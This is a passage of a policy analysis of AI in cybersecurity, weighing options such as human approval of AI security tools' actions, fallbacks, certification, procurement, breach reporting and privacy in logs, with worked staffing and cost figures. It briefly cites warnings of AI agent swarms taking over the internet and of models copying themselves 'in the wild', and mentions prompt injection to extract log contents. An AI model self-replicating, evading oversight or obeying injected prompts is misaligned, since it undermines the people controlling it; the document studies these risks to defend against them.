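| 99.9% | 63% | 8% |
| 99.99% | 10% | 0.02% |

At 99.9%, the weaker AI usually gets through a single barrier but rarely gets through three. This explains another argument Lohn collected, that defenders have an advantage because attackers must get past every layer of defense. The table overstates the attacker's chances by ignoring that each failed attempt could reveal a method to the defender. It also understates them, because some single flaws expose data directly, with no further barriers.

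The flaws each AI finds may not be a random selection either. If the defender's AI is stronger and finds every flaw the attacker's AI finds, the attacker has nothing left to use. The PHP case gives mixed evidence: two AI-assisted searches found the same flaw, but an earlier scan with a different model apparently produced no working attack.

Another argument that attackers gain more from AI is that defense has to be reliable. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded flights. To avoid such failures, a hospital may allow its systems to restart only at certain times, and faster AI does not help it during the wait. Attackers can tolerate many more failures because a crashed exploit usually does them little harm unless it exposes them.

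Yet Lohn thinks AI could also help defenders with this weakness. Organizations often install patches much later than their need for reliability requires, because they are short of staff or unsure what an update will break. If AI could test updates well enough to reassure them, they might install patches days or weeks earlier. Attackers may have less time to save because they already work quickly. AI could therefore make the need for reliability a bigger or smaller handicap, depending on what defenders use it for.

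### Familiar controls and an urgent deadline

After AI models broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, some people warned of attacks that nobody could control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months.

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collected responses from security practitioners who disagreed with Amodei's warning. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called it "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the agents would break in, stay on the machines or escape law enforcement. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, said companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behavior. He accepted that this would sacrifice some capability and speed, but called that a familiar trade-off in security.

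Matt Tait, who used to work for British signals intelligence, argued that the strongest models could not copy themselves and run "in the wild", because they need specialized machines that exist almost only in data centers. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could spread by itself across ordinary computers, but criminals can still use a model without owning the machines it runs on.

The practitioners were mostly discussing agents that AI companies run themselves. A company can limit the permissions of its own agents but not those of an attacker's agent. Permission limits still help the victim, because they restrict what an attacker's agent can do with a stolen password.

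CSIS agrees that AI could transform defense but thinks there is very little time. It calls for every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months. It says most assessments suggest China already has models comparable to the best American ones or will have them in slightly less than a year.

The urgency comes from what CSIS calls a transition period, in which attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it but defenders have to fit it into old systems and procedures. CSIS found that the strongest results for AI-enabled defense still came from pilots and controlled settings. It wants Congress to fund work in areas that may fall behind, including open-source software, small businesses and local utilities.

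The practitioners and CSIS disagree less than their tone suggests, because known controls can work well and still be missing from many of the places that need them. CSIS gives a good reason to act now, although its deadline is based on judgment rather than calculation, and the practitioners give a good reason to do so without panicking.

### What drives the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The National Academies expect AI to help attackers more in the near term and defenders more in the long term, but do not say when the change will happen. Paul England, a co-author, said the main task is to shorten the time before defenders gain more (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). The NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

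Counting successful attacks regularly, using the same definition each year, would help test these forecasts. Patch counts cannot test them because they rise when defenders find more flaws, even if attackers are no more successful.

The answer also depends on the target. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about "trailing-edge" organizations, whose security lags. Attackers have lacked the labor to go after all of them, and AI could remove that limit. Lohn describes a more hopeful possibility, in which expert-level AI gives small organizations the protection that only large companies can afford today. Small organizations also have a smaller attack surface, so they might become harder targets than large ones.

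After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that do not meet its basic security standards. It also warned against concluding that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organization. A single success rate would hide the difference between weakly and well-defended networks. To measure it, testers could run the same attack on a network with and without a security team, and incident reports could record the victim's size and whether it used protections such as multi-factor authentication.

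Patching speed determines whether defenders benefit from the flaws that AI finds. The NCSC says even state-sponsored attackers often use vulnerabilities that victims have not patched in time. The most useful figure would be the time needed to patch, say, 90% of affected systems, compared with the time attackers take to start using the flaw.

People also make different assumptions about who will have the strongest models. Early access, as in Project Glasswing, gives selected defenders a head start. KBY Technologies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC expects open models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027. The National Academies think limits on access can gain time but will not last.

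Testing each new open model on the same networks would show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The gap matters less for the weakest targets, since the firewall attacker needed only commercial AI services and common passwords. For everyone else, its value depends on how much they can fix before it closes. A six-month head start is not enough for the hospital if it needs a year to replace a system that no longer receives patches.

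## Options for limiting and checking AI security tools

A hospital that cannot patch in time has to stop intruders quickly, and an AI tool can help only if the hospital lets it act. Suppose that at 3 a.m. the hospital's AI security tool flags the server with the medication records as controlled by an attacker and recommends disconnecting it from the network. Disconnecting the server could keep ransomware from spreading if the tool is right, but a false alarm would make nurses lose access to the records in the middle of a shift.

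Six of GAO's policy options would affect what happens next:

| Policy option | What it changes for the server |
|---|---|
| Deterministic fallback | Fixed rules or a technician can disconnect the server if the AI fails |
| Human authorization of consequential actions | A person decides before the AI disconnects anything |
| Restriction pending certification | The AI can recommend disconnecting the server but cannot do it until it has a certificate |
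| Validation before and during deployment | The hospital tests the AI's decisions first and keeps checking them afterward |
| Risk-based purchasing | The hospital demands more from the supplier because the tool can disconnect servers |
| Evaluation of value gained | The hospital finds out whether the tool prevents more harm than it causes |

### A fallback for when the AI fails

An AI tool can stop working when the hospital most needs it, for instance because the supplier's service is down or an attacker has cut the internet connection. The hospital can still respond if it has a fallback, such as a rule that blocks a server's outside connections when the server suddenly starts encrypting thousands of files, plus written instructions for the technician on duty.

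Technicians can read such a rule and know in advance what it will do. But it will miss attacks that do not match it, and it may trigger when a harmless backup program encrypts files.

GAO counts two reasons to use a fallback: the AI is offline, or it is still running but making bad decisions. Bad decisions are harder to detect than an outage, so the hospital could test the AI with a few known attacks every hour and switch to the fallback if it misses one.

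The hospital also has to decide what to do with each server when nobody is sure. The medication server should probably stay connected, while a server that only runs the guest Wi-Fi can go offline with little harm.

The main drawback of a fallback is that an organization must maintain two systems and staff must practice with the one they rarely use. The fallback must also be independent of the AI. For example, CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update would also have crashed a fallback on the same computers.

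### How many people approval takes

Human authorization could prevent a wrong disconnection because a person may know something the AI does not, such as that a technician is moving files that night. GAO's option covers only "consequential" actions. Approving every action would take a lot of people. Suppose a large organization's AI tools make 200 requests an hour, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each:

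reviewers needed = 200 × 3 minutes ÷ 60 minutes = 10

The organization needs ten reviewers at all times. Covering all 168 hours in a week would take 42 full-time employees working 40 hours each, before accounting for leave. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, their pay alone would be about $3 million a year.

Ten is also too few in practice, because requests do not arrive evenly. Ten reviewers can only just keep up on average, so they have no spare time to clear the backlog from a busy spell. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others:

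| Reviewers on duty | Average wait before the review | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 | 40 seconds | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| 13 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes 17 seconds |

The waits could be much longer during an attack. If requests doubled to 400 for an hour, 12 reviewers could handle only 240. The other 160 would take another 40 minutes.

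The hypothetical hospital would have far less review work. In the triage example, the best AI system left about 31 alerts a day for a person to review, which would take about an hour and a half. But the hospital would still need someone available overnight.

### Whether a person can decide in time

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another in 2025. A three-minute review would usually leave time to disconnect the server if the AI noticed the intruder early, but it would be far too slow for the fastest case, which took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data theft began within four minutes, so a five-minute decision would have come too late.

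AI agents can run many commands during a review. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Nicole (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers as saying that an agent used by the group Vault Panda ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. At that pace, the agent would run about 57 commands during a three-minute review. Meyers also said CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that.

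Reviewers may also get more requests. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), CrowdStrike now gets 2.5 times as many leads triggered by AI agents as by people. If an organization's 200 requests an hour grew by the same factor, it would need at least 25 reviewers.

Google Cloud (2026) goes further, arguing that attackers' speed makes "human-speed triage obsolete". Its evidence is Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds for the hand-off between criminal groups, down from a median of more than eight hours in 2022. This is weak support for such a broad claim, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the original break-in, so a quick hand-off does not mean that the attackers have already done their damage. Many of the intruders in Mandiant's cases also went unnoticed for weeks, and a few minutes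 of review would make little difference in those cases. CrowdStrike and Google both sell automated defenses, so they have a commercial interest in making people seem too slow.

Reviewers can also make the wrong decision. If they caught wrong server disconnections no more often than analysts in Bono's phishing experiment caught wrongly flagged emails, they would stop fewer than half of them. The hospital could improve on this by showing reviewers the original logs along with the AI's summary. Requiring approval doesn't help when the AI dismisses an attack as harmless, because it then sends no request to a reviewer.

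### Approving fewer actions

Some officials say they lack the resources for any human review. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back.

Rojas was discussing AI in government generally and gave no staffing figures, but the calculation above supports him if people have to approve everything. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks, and kept a well-protected buffer zone between its network and the outside. He also wants continuous monitoring.

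Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection took the opposite view at the same event. He favors keeping people in the loop and said that anyone who gives "a gun to a child" is still responsible for the consequences.

One compromise is to require approval only for high-impact actions. If those make up 5% of the 200 requests, reviewers get ten an hour, which is half an hour of work. One reviewer at a time could handle them, with an average wait of three minutes per request. Adding a second reviewer would cut the wait to about 12 seconds. Keeping two on duty would take eight or nine full-time jobs instead of 42.

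The hospital would have to decide in advance which actions are high-impact. Disconnecting a receptionist's laptop may not need approval, but disconnecting the medication server does. The list goes out of date whenever doctors start to depend on a new system.

The other compromise is to let the AI take reversible actions by itself. The hospital then has to consider whether the effects of an action are reversible, as well as the action itself. A technician can reconnect a disconnected server in seconds, but a patient may have received the wrong dose in the meantime.

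The AI could take a more limited action and block the medication server's connections to the internet and other servers for 15 minutes. It would leave the nurses' access alone and call a technician. This might not stop an attacker who is already using a nurse's computer, but it would make it harder for an attacker to steal data or spread to other servers.

Limited actions also need less evidence. Ignoring harm that money cannot measure, the hospital should act if the probability of a real attack is higher than:

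minimum probability = cost of the action ÷ loss it would prevent

If a full disconnection costs $200,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss, the AI should be at least 20% sure that an attack is under way before disconnecting. If a limited block costs $10,000 and would prevent the same loss, 1% is enough. In practice, the limited block would probably prevent less of the loss.

An attacker who learns how the AI responds could make it disconnect healthy servers. The hospital can limit the damage by capping how many servers the AI may disconnect before a person has to step in.

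### What certification would require

The strictest of the six options is to restrict "autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions pending certification". It addresses the danger of a tool that acts alone and may respond differently to the same evidence. If the restriction applies only to tools with both traits, the hospital could still use generative AI that waits for approval or a fixed rule that acts alone.

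In its summary, GAO does not say what certification would involve. A certifier would have to settle at least four things:

- **What the certificate covers.** A model can behave differently with other instructions, tools or permissions, so the certifier would have to test the whole product.
- **How many mistakes are acceptable.** Wrong disconnections and missed attacks need separate limits, and strict limits require large tests because the tool's answers vary.
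- **How well the product resists attack.** The tests should include prompt injection and corrupted data.
- **When the certificate expires.** If the supplier replaces the model, the old test results may no longer apply.

The National Academies say that generative AI lacks "clear behavioral guarantees", so even careful certification could provide only limited assurance. A certificate would mostly describe how a product performed in tests, and both the tests and the certificate could go out of date quickly.

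GAO's summary does not name a certifier either. There are several candidates, and each has a drawback:

| Possible certifier | Reason to choose it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the federal AI testing center | It already tests models' cyber abilities | Testing what a model can attack is different from testing whether a product makes safe decisions |
| CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | It knows how defenders work | It was still new to AI automation itself in May |
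| A private laboratory | It could specialize and test many products | It may want to please the suppliers who pay it |
| An official at the agency using the tool | The official knows the network and can decide quickly | The same agency may be under pressure to adopt AI |

For federal agencies, the last option would require the least new administrative structure, because agency heads can already delegate decisions about accepting AI risks. A hospital has no in-house equivalent of CAISI, so it would probably have to rely on another organization's certificate.

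The hospital would need to see how the certifier reached its decision. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new federal process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. Many details of that process are still confidential. If the details of certification were also confidential, the hospital could not tell whether the tests resembled its own network.

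The biggest drawback of restricting AI security tools until they are certified is delay. If nobody sets up a certification program, the restriction becomes a ban, while attackers can keep using uncertified AI. A program that approves almost everything would also be bad, because hospitals might remove their other safeguards once a tool is certified.

### Checking the AI's decisions before and during use

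The hospital can do much of this testing without waiting for a certifier. It could first replay old incidents and stage practice attacks, then run the AI for a few months in "shadow mode", where it records the actions it would take but cannot carry them out. Technicians would review each proposed disconnection.

Shadow mode is safe, but it produces evidence slowly. If the AI proposes one disconnection a week, a three-month trial produces 13 decisions, and even if all 13 are correct, the error rate could still be 20%. The hospital therefore also needs the replays and staged attacks.

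Once the AI is in use, ordinary software can check each decision before it takes effect. At 3 a.m., it could confirm that the log entries the AI cites exist, that they concern the medication server, and that the server is not on the list of those that need approval. These checks take less than a second and would catch an invented log entry, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from real entries.

A second AI could look for that kind of mistake, but it may make the same one. The hospital should test the second AI too, because the agents in the alert study by Tsegai and colleagues did worse when they reviewed their own work.

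### Federal rules for high-impact AI

Federal agencies already have to do some of this under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. According to GAO's summary of the definition, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights and human safety.

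According to the National Law Review, agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects before and throughout its use, and allow people to intervene. OMB also requires a plan to stop using AI that performs badly until the agency has fixed the problem. Agencies can carry out such a plan much more easily if they have a fallback. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* says agencies should have human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms in federal health care.

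These rules would apply to the imaginary hospital only if a federal agency, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, ran it. Even then, whether the tool is classified as high-impact depends on what it does. Disconnecting a medication server is probably a high-impact use because it could affect patients' safety, but guarding a travel booking system with the same product probably is not. The rules exclude AI used as part of a national security system.

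Agencies have some room to interpret "high-impact" narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants unlikely to be high-impact. An agency might similarly argue that its security AI only supports a technician who makes the decision. That would be a poor reason to skip testing if the technician approves nearly everything the AI suggests. Agencies can also waive the minimum practices, but they have to report the waivers publicly and justify them.

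### The DHS tool that was not AI

Rules for AI work only if an organization knows which of its tools use AI. In a 2024 audit, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had included a tool that was not AI in its list of AI systems. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* identifies the tool as Automated Scoring and Feedback, which models cybersecurity threats. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but did not confirm that they were AI. GAO said the mistake raised questions about the reliability of the whole list.

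GAO made eight recommendations in its audit and has closed all of them as implemented, based on work the department completed between September 2024 and January 2025. Each part of the department now has an inventory manager, who must consult people with technical knowledge of a tool before listing it. For the other cybersecurity tool on the list, CISA documented where the data came from, began tracking false detections on a dashboard that analysts check monthly, and wrote a monitoring plan with manual and automatic tests.

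These changes improve procedure, but they do not show that the list is now accurate, because GAO's explanations for closing the recommendations describe new guidance, plans and measurements rather than a new check of the entries.

Mistaking ordinary software for AI mostly wastes effort, but overlooking AI is more dangerous because nobody will test or restrict it. This could happen if a supplier adds generative AI to a security product that a hospital bought years ago. During GAO's 2026 audit of AI purchases, leaders at one agency pointed out a recent AI use that was missing from the public list, though it may have been too new to be included.

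### Buying AI according to its risk

A hospital has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. Under a risk-based approach, a tool that just drafts reports might need only a short review. For a tool that can disconnect servers, the hospital could demand the right to test it, full logs, a way to switch it off, and notice before the supplier changes the model.

Notice matters especially when a buyer pays for AI as a continuing service, which is how officials told GAO they buy it. The supplier provides the outputs, so it could replace the model that the hospital tested without the hospital installing anything.

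In some of the purchases GAO examined, companies introduced AI to agencies that had not set specific requirements for it. This can bring in useful ideas, but an agency that has not defined what a product should do will find it hard to tell whether the product does it.

OMB issued separate guidance on buying AI in April 2025 and wants agencies to share what they learn through an online collection run by the General Services Administration (GSA). GAO reviewed 13 purchases and found that the four agencies involved were not ready to share lessons, because their policies did not require officials to collect them, such as useful contract terms on testing and data rights.

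A newer GSA clause puts some requirements directly into contracts. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, though the formal rulemaking continues (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. For the medication server, it would help to see that the AI's confidence was only 30%, but "reasonable efforts" sets no maximum error rate.

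The clause may do more to protect data. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed a test of whether data reveal how the government operates, even if no single record does. The final definition uses nearly the same test. A year of logins in a security log, for example, can show who has access to what, though a single login reveals little.

Much of the debate about the clause concerned political bias, which has little bearing on whether an AI can recognize a compromised server. The final version covers bias more briefly, but the government can still check models for "unsolicited ideological content".

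Some suppliers may respond to demanding contracts by charging more or declining to bid. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, says parts of the GSA clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. A small hospital may be unable to change a large supplier's standard contract. A risk rating can also become wrong after the purchase, for instance if an update lets a report-writing tool change firewall settings.

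### Measuring whether the tool is worth it

A tool can pass its tests and still cost more than it saves. Suppose the hospital estimates these yearly effects:

| Effect | Yearly value |
|---|---|
| Saves 3,000 hours of analysts' work at $60 an hour | +$180,000 |
| Cuts the chance of a $10 million ransomware attack from 5% to 3% | +$200,000 |
| License and maintenance | −$200,000 |
| Four wrong disconnections at $25,000 each | −$100,000 |
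| Total | +$80,000 |

If the tool cuts the chance of an attack only to 4%, the hospital loses $20,000 a year instead. The chance of an attack with the tool is the hardest number in the table to measure. At 5% a year, the hospital would expect one attack every 20 years, so it could not tell from its own experience whether the risk had fallen. Many hospitals would have to pool their results to find out.

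Meanwhile, the hospital can measure how long staff spend on each alert, how often the AI is wrong and how long mistaken disconnections last. It should be careful with detection counts, because a tool that raises more false alarms can appear to be doing more.

It should also compare the AI with the cheapest realistic alternative, such as the two-rule shortcut that beat the best AI system on the alert study's unusually uniform data. If a hospital compares its AI only with having no protection, it could pay for something a simple rule could do.

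## Options for rules, information sharing, privacy and the workforce

The imaginary hospital can test and limit its own AI tools, but it cannot change breach-reporting rules or make another hospital warn it about an attack. GAO's eight remaining options mostly address problems like these, so many need Congress, federal agencies or whole industries to act. Two options concern privacy, two concern the workforce, and the others cover security rules, information sharing, basic security practices and research.

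The White House had started on some of these options before GAO published its list. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which covers patching, shared work on software flaws, research grants and hiring.

### One breach, several reports

GAO's option on rules is to harmonize cybersecurity requirements. Suppose attackers encrypt the hospital's servers, copy patient records and demand a ransom, which the hospital pays. They also take sensitive data that the hospital holds under a federal research contract. Counting rules that are not yet in force, the hospital would owe at least five reports:

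| What the hospital reports | Who needs to know | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours | Not yet |
| The ransom payment | CISA | 24 hours after paying | Not yet |
| The breach of contract data | The federal government | 72 hours | Not yet |
| The breach of health records | Patients and the federal health department | 60 days, for a large breach | Yes |
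| The breach of personal data | Affected residents and often state officials | Varies by state | Yes |

The first two duties come from the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives the deadlines. The third comes from upcoming rules for contractors, which Starks describes in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026).

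The rules also differ in what counts as a breach. If a thief steals a laptop with unencrypted patient records, the hospital has to tell the patients, but the theft may not be serious enough to report to CISA. Staff have to check each incident against every rule. If each report takes six hours, the five reports take 30 hours, and much of that work falls in the first three days, when the same people are trying to restore the servers.

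Representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder, according to *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026). *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, explains that a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

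CIRCIA could reduce the overlap or add to it, depending on the final rule. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The act lets an organization skip the report to CISA if it gives another federal agency similar information on a similar schedule and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. That exception would not cover the hospital's health records report, because its 60-day deadline is much longer than CIRCIA's 72 hours.

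CISA missed the October 2025 deadline that Congress set for the rule. A partial shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security then forced CISA to postpone public meetings planned for March and April 2026, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. CISA held the meetings in June (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In the meantime, CISA has expanded its existing report form to ask for more detail on attackers' methods (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

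CISA will also need people to read the reports. According to PwC, the proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations. If one in 20 reported one incident a year, CISA would receive about 15,800 reports, or 43 a day.

Congress, the White House and regulators could all harmonize breach-reporting rules, but the rules have different purposes. Patients need to know that someone has their records, while CISA wants to warn other possible victims quickly. A single deadline would probably be too late for CISA or too early for an accurate letter to patients. Shared definitions and a common form look more achievable, although Congress would have to override state laws to make them apply nationwide.

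Pearl (2026) argues in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that fixing these inefficiencies matters less than ever, because AI can do much of the compliance work. AI could turn one set of facts into five reports, but the hospital would still have to check each one, and AI cannot settle what a regulator meant by a vague definition. Pearl's argument is stronger for paperwork than for conflicting rules.

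Voluntary guidance could also give organizations a common starting point. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attacks that use AI. Regulators that based their requirements on such a profile would at least use the same terms.

### How a warning gets from one victim to others

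GAO's option to improve cyber threat information sharing is about warnings that arrive early enough to prevent an attack. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for Congress, describes the main federal system, Automated Indicator Sharing. CRS's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) defines an indicator as a technical sign that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have happened. A warning from the hospital could travel like this:

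1. The hospital's security software finds malware that contacts a server at a particular internet address. The address is the indicator.
2. The hospital removes personal information, such as the name of the nurse whose laptop had the malware.
3. It sends the address to CISA, directly or through an industry group.
4. CISA's server passes the address on to everyone in the program.
5. A clinic's security equipment receives it and blocks connections to that address.

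An organization joins by agreeing to the terms in writing and connecting a server to its security equipment. Machines can then share indicators in real time. The organization also receives information through the program, and government agencies supply most of the program's indicators.

Sharing warnings quickly matters a lot. Suppose an attacker uses one server to attack 240 clinics at ten an hour, and half of the clinics automatically block any address shared in a warning. If a hospital's warning with the server's address arrives after two hours, 220 clinics have not yet been attacked, and the warning protects 110 of them. If the warning arrives after 20 hours because the hospital's lawyers had to approve it, it protects only 20 of the remaining 40.

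An attacker can get around a blocked address by moving to another server. A description of the attacker's method stays useful for longer, but security equipment cannot block a method as easily as an address. The benefit of sharing information is therefore often temporary, and AI may shorten it further by helping attackers change their tools.

CIRCIA does not replace this system. CRS explains that CIRCIA reports go only from victims to the government and describe past incidents. The sharing program runs continuously and sends information to many participants who may not have been attacked yet.

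### A legal protection that keeps expiring

A company that shares an indicator might worry that a customer will sue it, a competitor will accuse it of collusion, or a journalist will obtain the information through a public records request. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat information according to its rules, and exempts that information from federal and state disclosure laws.

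According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), sharing under the act also does not waive legal privilege, and the government can make only limited use of the information to enforce regulations. However, the firm says the liability protection covers monitoring but not operating defensive measures. If the hospital acted on a shared indicator and wrongly cut off a supplier, the supplier might still be able to sue.

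The act was originally due to last ten years. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and Congress has since extended them for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Bureaucracy Times points out that GAO reports experts' wish for a long-term renewal but doesn't mention this date.

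Both parties support a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he wants Congress to add a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension without changes. Congress could also renew the law through the annual defense bill, since the House version would extend it through 2035.

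It is not clear how much damage the uncertainty has done. In early November, 35 industry groups asked Congress for the long extension. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that they cited AI threats as a reason. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. His members had already decided to share, so they are the companies least likely to stop. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting.

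Companies also hold back information for reasons other than fear of legal consequences. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, an article by the law firm Wiley, lists three: the act covers a narrow range of information, government agencies share too little in return, and much of what participants receive has little value. Renewing the act without changes would not solve any of these problems.

A revised act could cover more, and AI is a good reason to expand it, since the current act does not specifically mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could be read to cover much of what companies need, but he would add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. He favors a medium-term renewal now to give Congress time to write the new definitions. That order seems sensible, because an argument over definitions could otherwise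 cause another lapse.

The executive order told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with security agencies and with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws and help distribute patches. It could reduce the kind of duplicate work PHP's maintainers faced when two AI-assisted teams reported the same flaw on the same day.

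CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two problems with the order's approach. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Collecting sensitive threat data in federal systems could also attract attackers, and a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be especially useful to them.

### Basic security practices

GAO also includes an option to apply basic cybersecurity practices better. The attack that broke into more than 600 firewalls, mostly by trying common passwords, is strong evidence for this option. A hospital can require multi-factor authentication or take a login page off the open internet without a new law.

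Federal agencies have less choice. The executive order required CISA to issue binding directives to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems. Days later, CISA issued one with deadlines as short as three days for patching the most dangerous flaws, though even three days would have been too slow for July's WordPress flaw. The directive is the clearest case of the order already putting one of GAO's options into practice.

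The directive does not apply to hospitals, banks or state governments, and the order sets no deadlines for them. Instead, the order requires CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate". CRS notes that the order depends on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for this help.

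The main obstacles are a lack of money and staff. A rural hospital may have one technician, who already knows that the firewall needs an update but cannot take it offline during the day. A better AI scanner would only add to the technician's list of unfixed problems. Paying for updates to be installed, or for a team shared by several hospitals, would probably help more.

The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies replace old systems that no longer receive patches, also depends on a law that expires on 11 December.

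### Personal data in security logs

AI security tools need logs, and logs contain a lot about people. The record of the accountant's 3 a.m. login can include her name, her home internet address and the names of the files she opened, some of which may contain patients' names. A tool that checks suspicious emails may read the whole message. The hospital already had this information before it bought an AI tool, but AI can expose it in new ways:

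- **Through the supplier.** If the AI runs on the supplier's computers, the logs leave the hospital, and the supplier may keep copies.
- **Through inference.** AI can combine thousands of dull entries into a picture of someone's life. Regular visits to a clinic's website during lunch, for example, could suggest an illness.
- **Through its answers.** An employee who may not open the logs might be able to ask the AI what is in them. An attacker could try the same thing with prompt injection.

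The hospital could replace names with codes before the AI reads the logs and keep the list of codes elsewhere. The AI could still see that the same person logged in twice. But a code does not always hide who someone is. If only one of the hospital's 12 finance employees lives in a particular town, a finance login from that town identifies her.

Removing the employee's department and location would protect her better, but the AI could no longer detect that someone in finance was using an unusual server. Experts described this trade-off to GAO for a separate 2026 report on AI and privacy in federal agencies. According to HSToday's *GAO: Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*, they warned that AI may reveal sensitive information in raw data, that agencies lack technology for using AI with suitable privacy protections, and that changing or removing data can make AI perform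 worse.

GAO formally recommended that OMB give agencies more direction on these risks and challenges, whereas *AI and Cybersecurity* presents closing gaps in AI-related privacy risks as a broader option. Useful guidance would specify which fields an agency should remove from logs for each task. For example, a tool that looks for malware on a laptop rarely needs the owner's name, but one that investigates stolen passwords needs to connect events to a person.

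OMB's guidance would cover only federal agencies. A private hospital could get some of the same protection through its contract, for instance by forbidding the supplier to train models on the hospital's logs and requiring it to delete them after 30 days. The hospital could also run the AI on its own hardware, as the university in the Banstola study did, though a small hospital may not be able to afford hardware for a strong model.

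GAO's other privacy option is to establish a senior role to manage privacy risks from AI. This person could decide whether the security team may send emails to an outside AI. US health privacy rules already require hospitals to have a privacy official, so a hospital could give that person the job instead of creating a new post.

A privacy official's authority to refuse a tool matters more than the official's title. An official who learns about a tool after the purchase can do little except write a warning. The official also needs to know enough about security to judge how much less effective the tool would be without certain data. Otherwise, the security team can claim that it needs everything. In a small organization, the same person may run both security and privacy, leaving nobody to object.

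### Research on adopting AI safely

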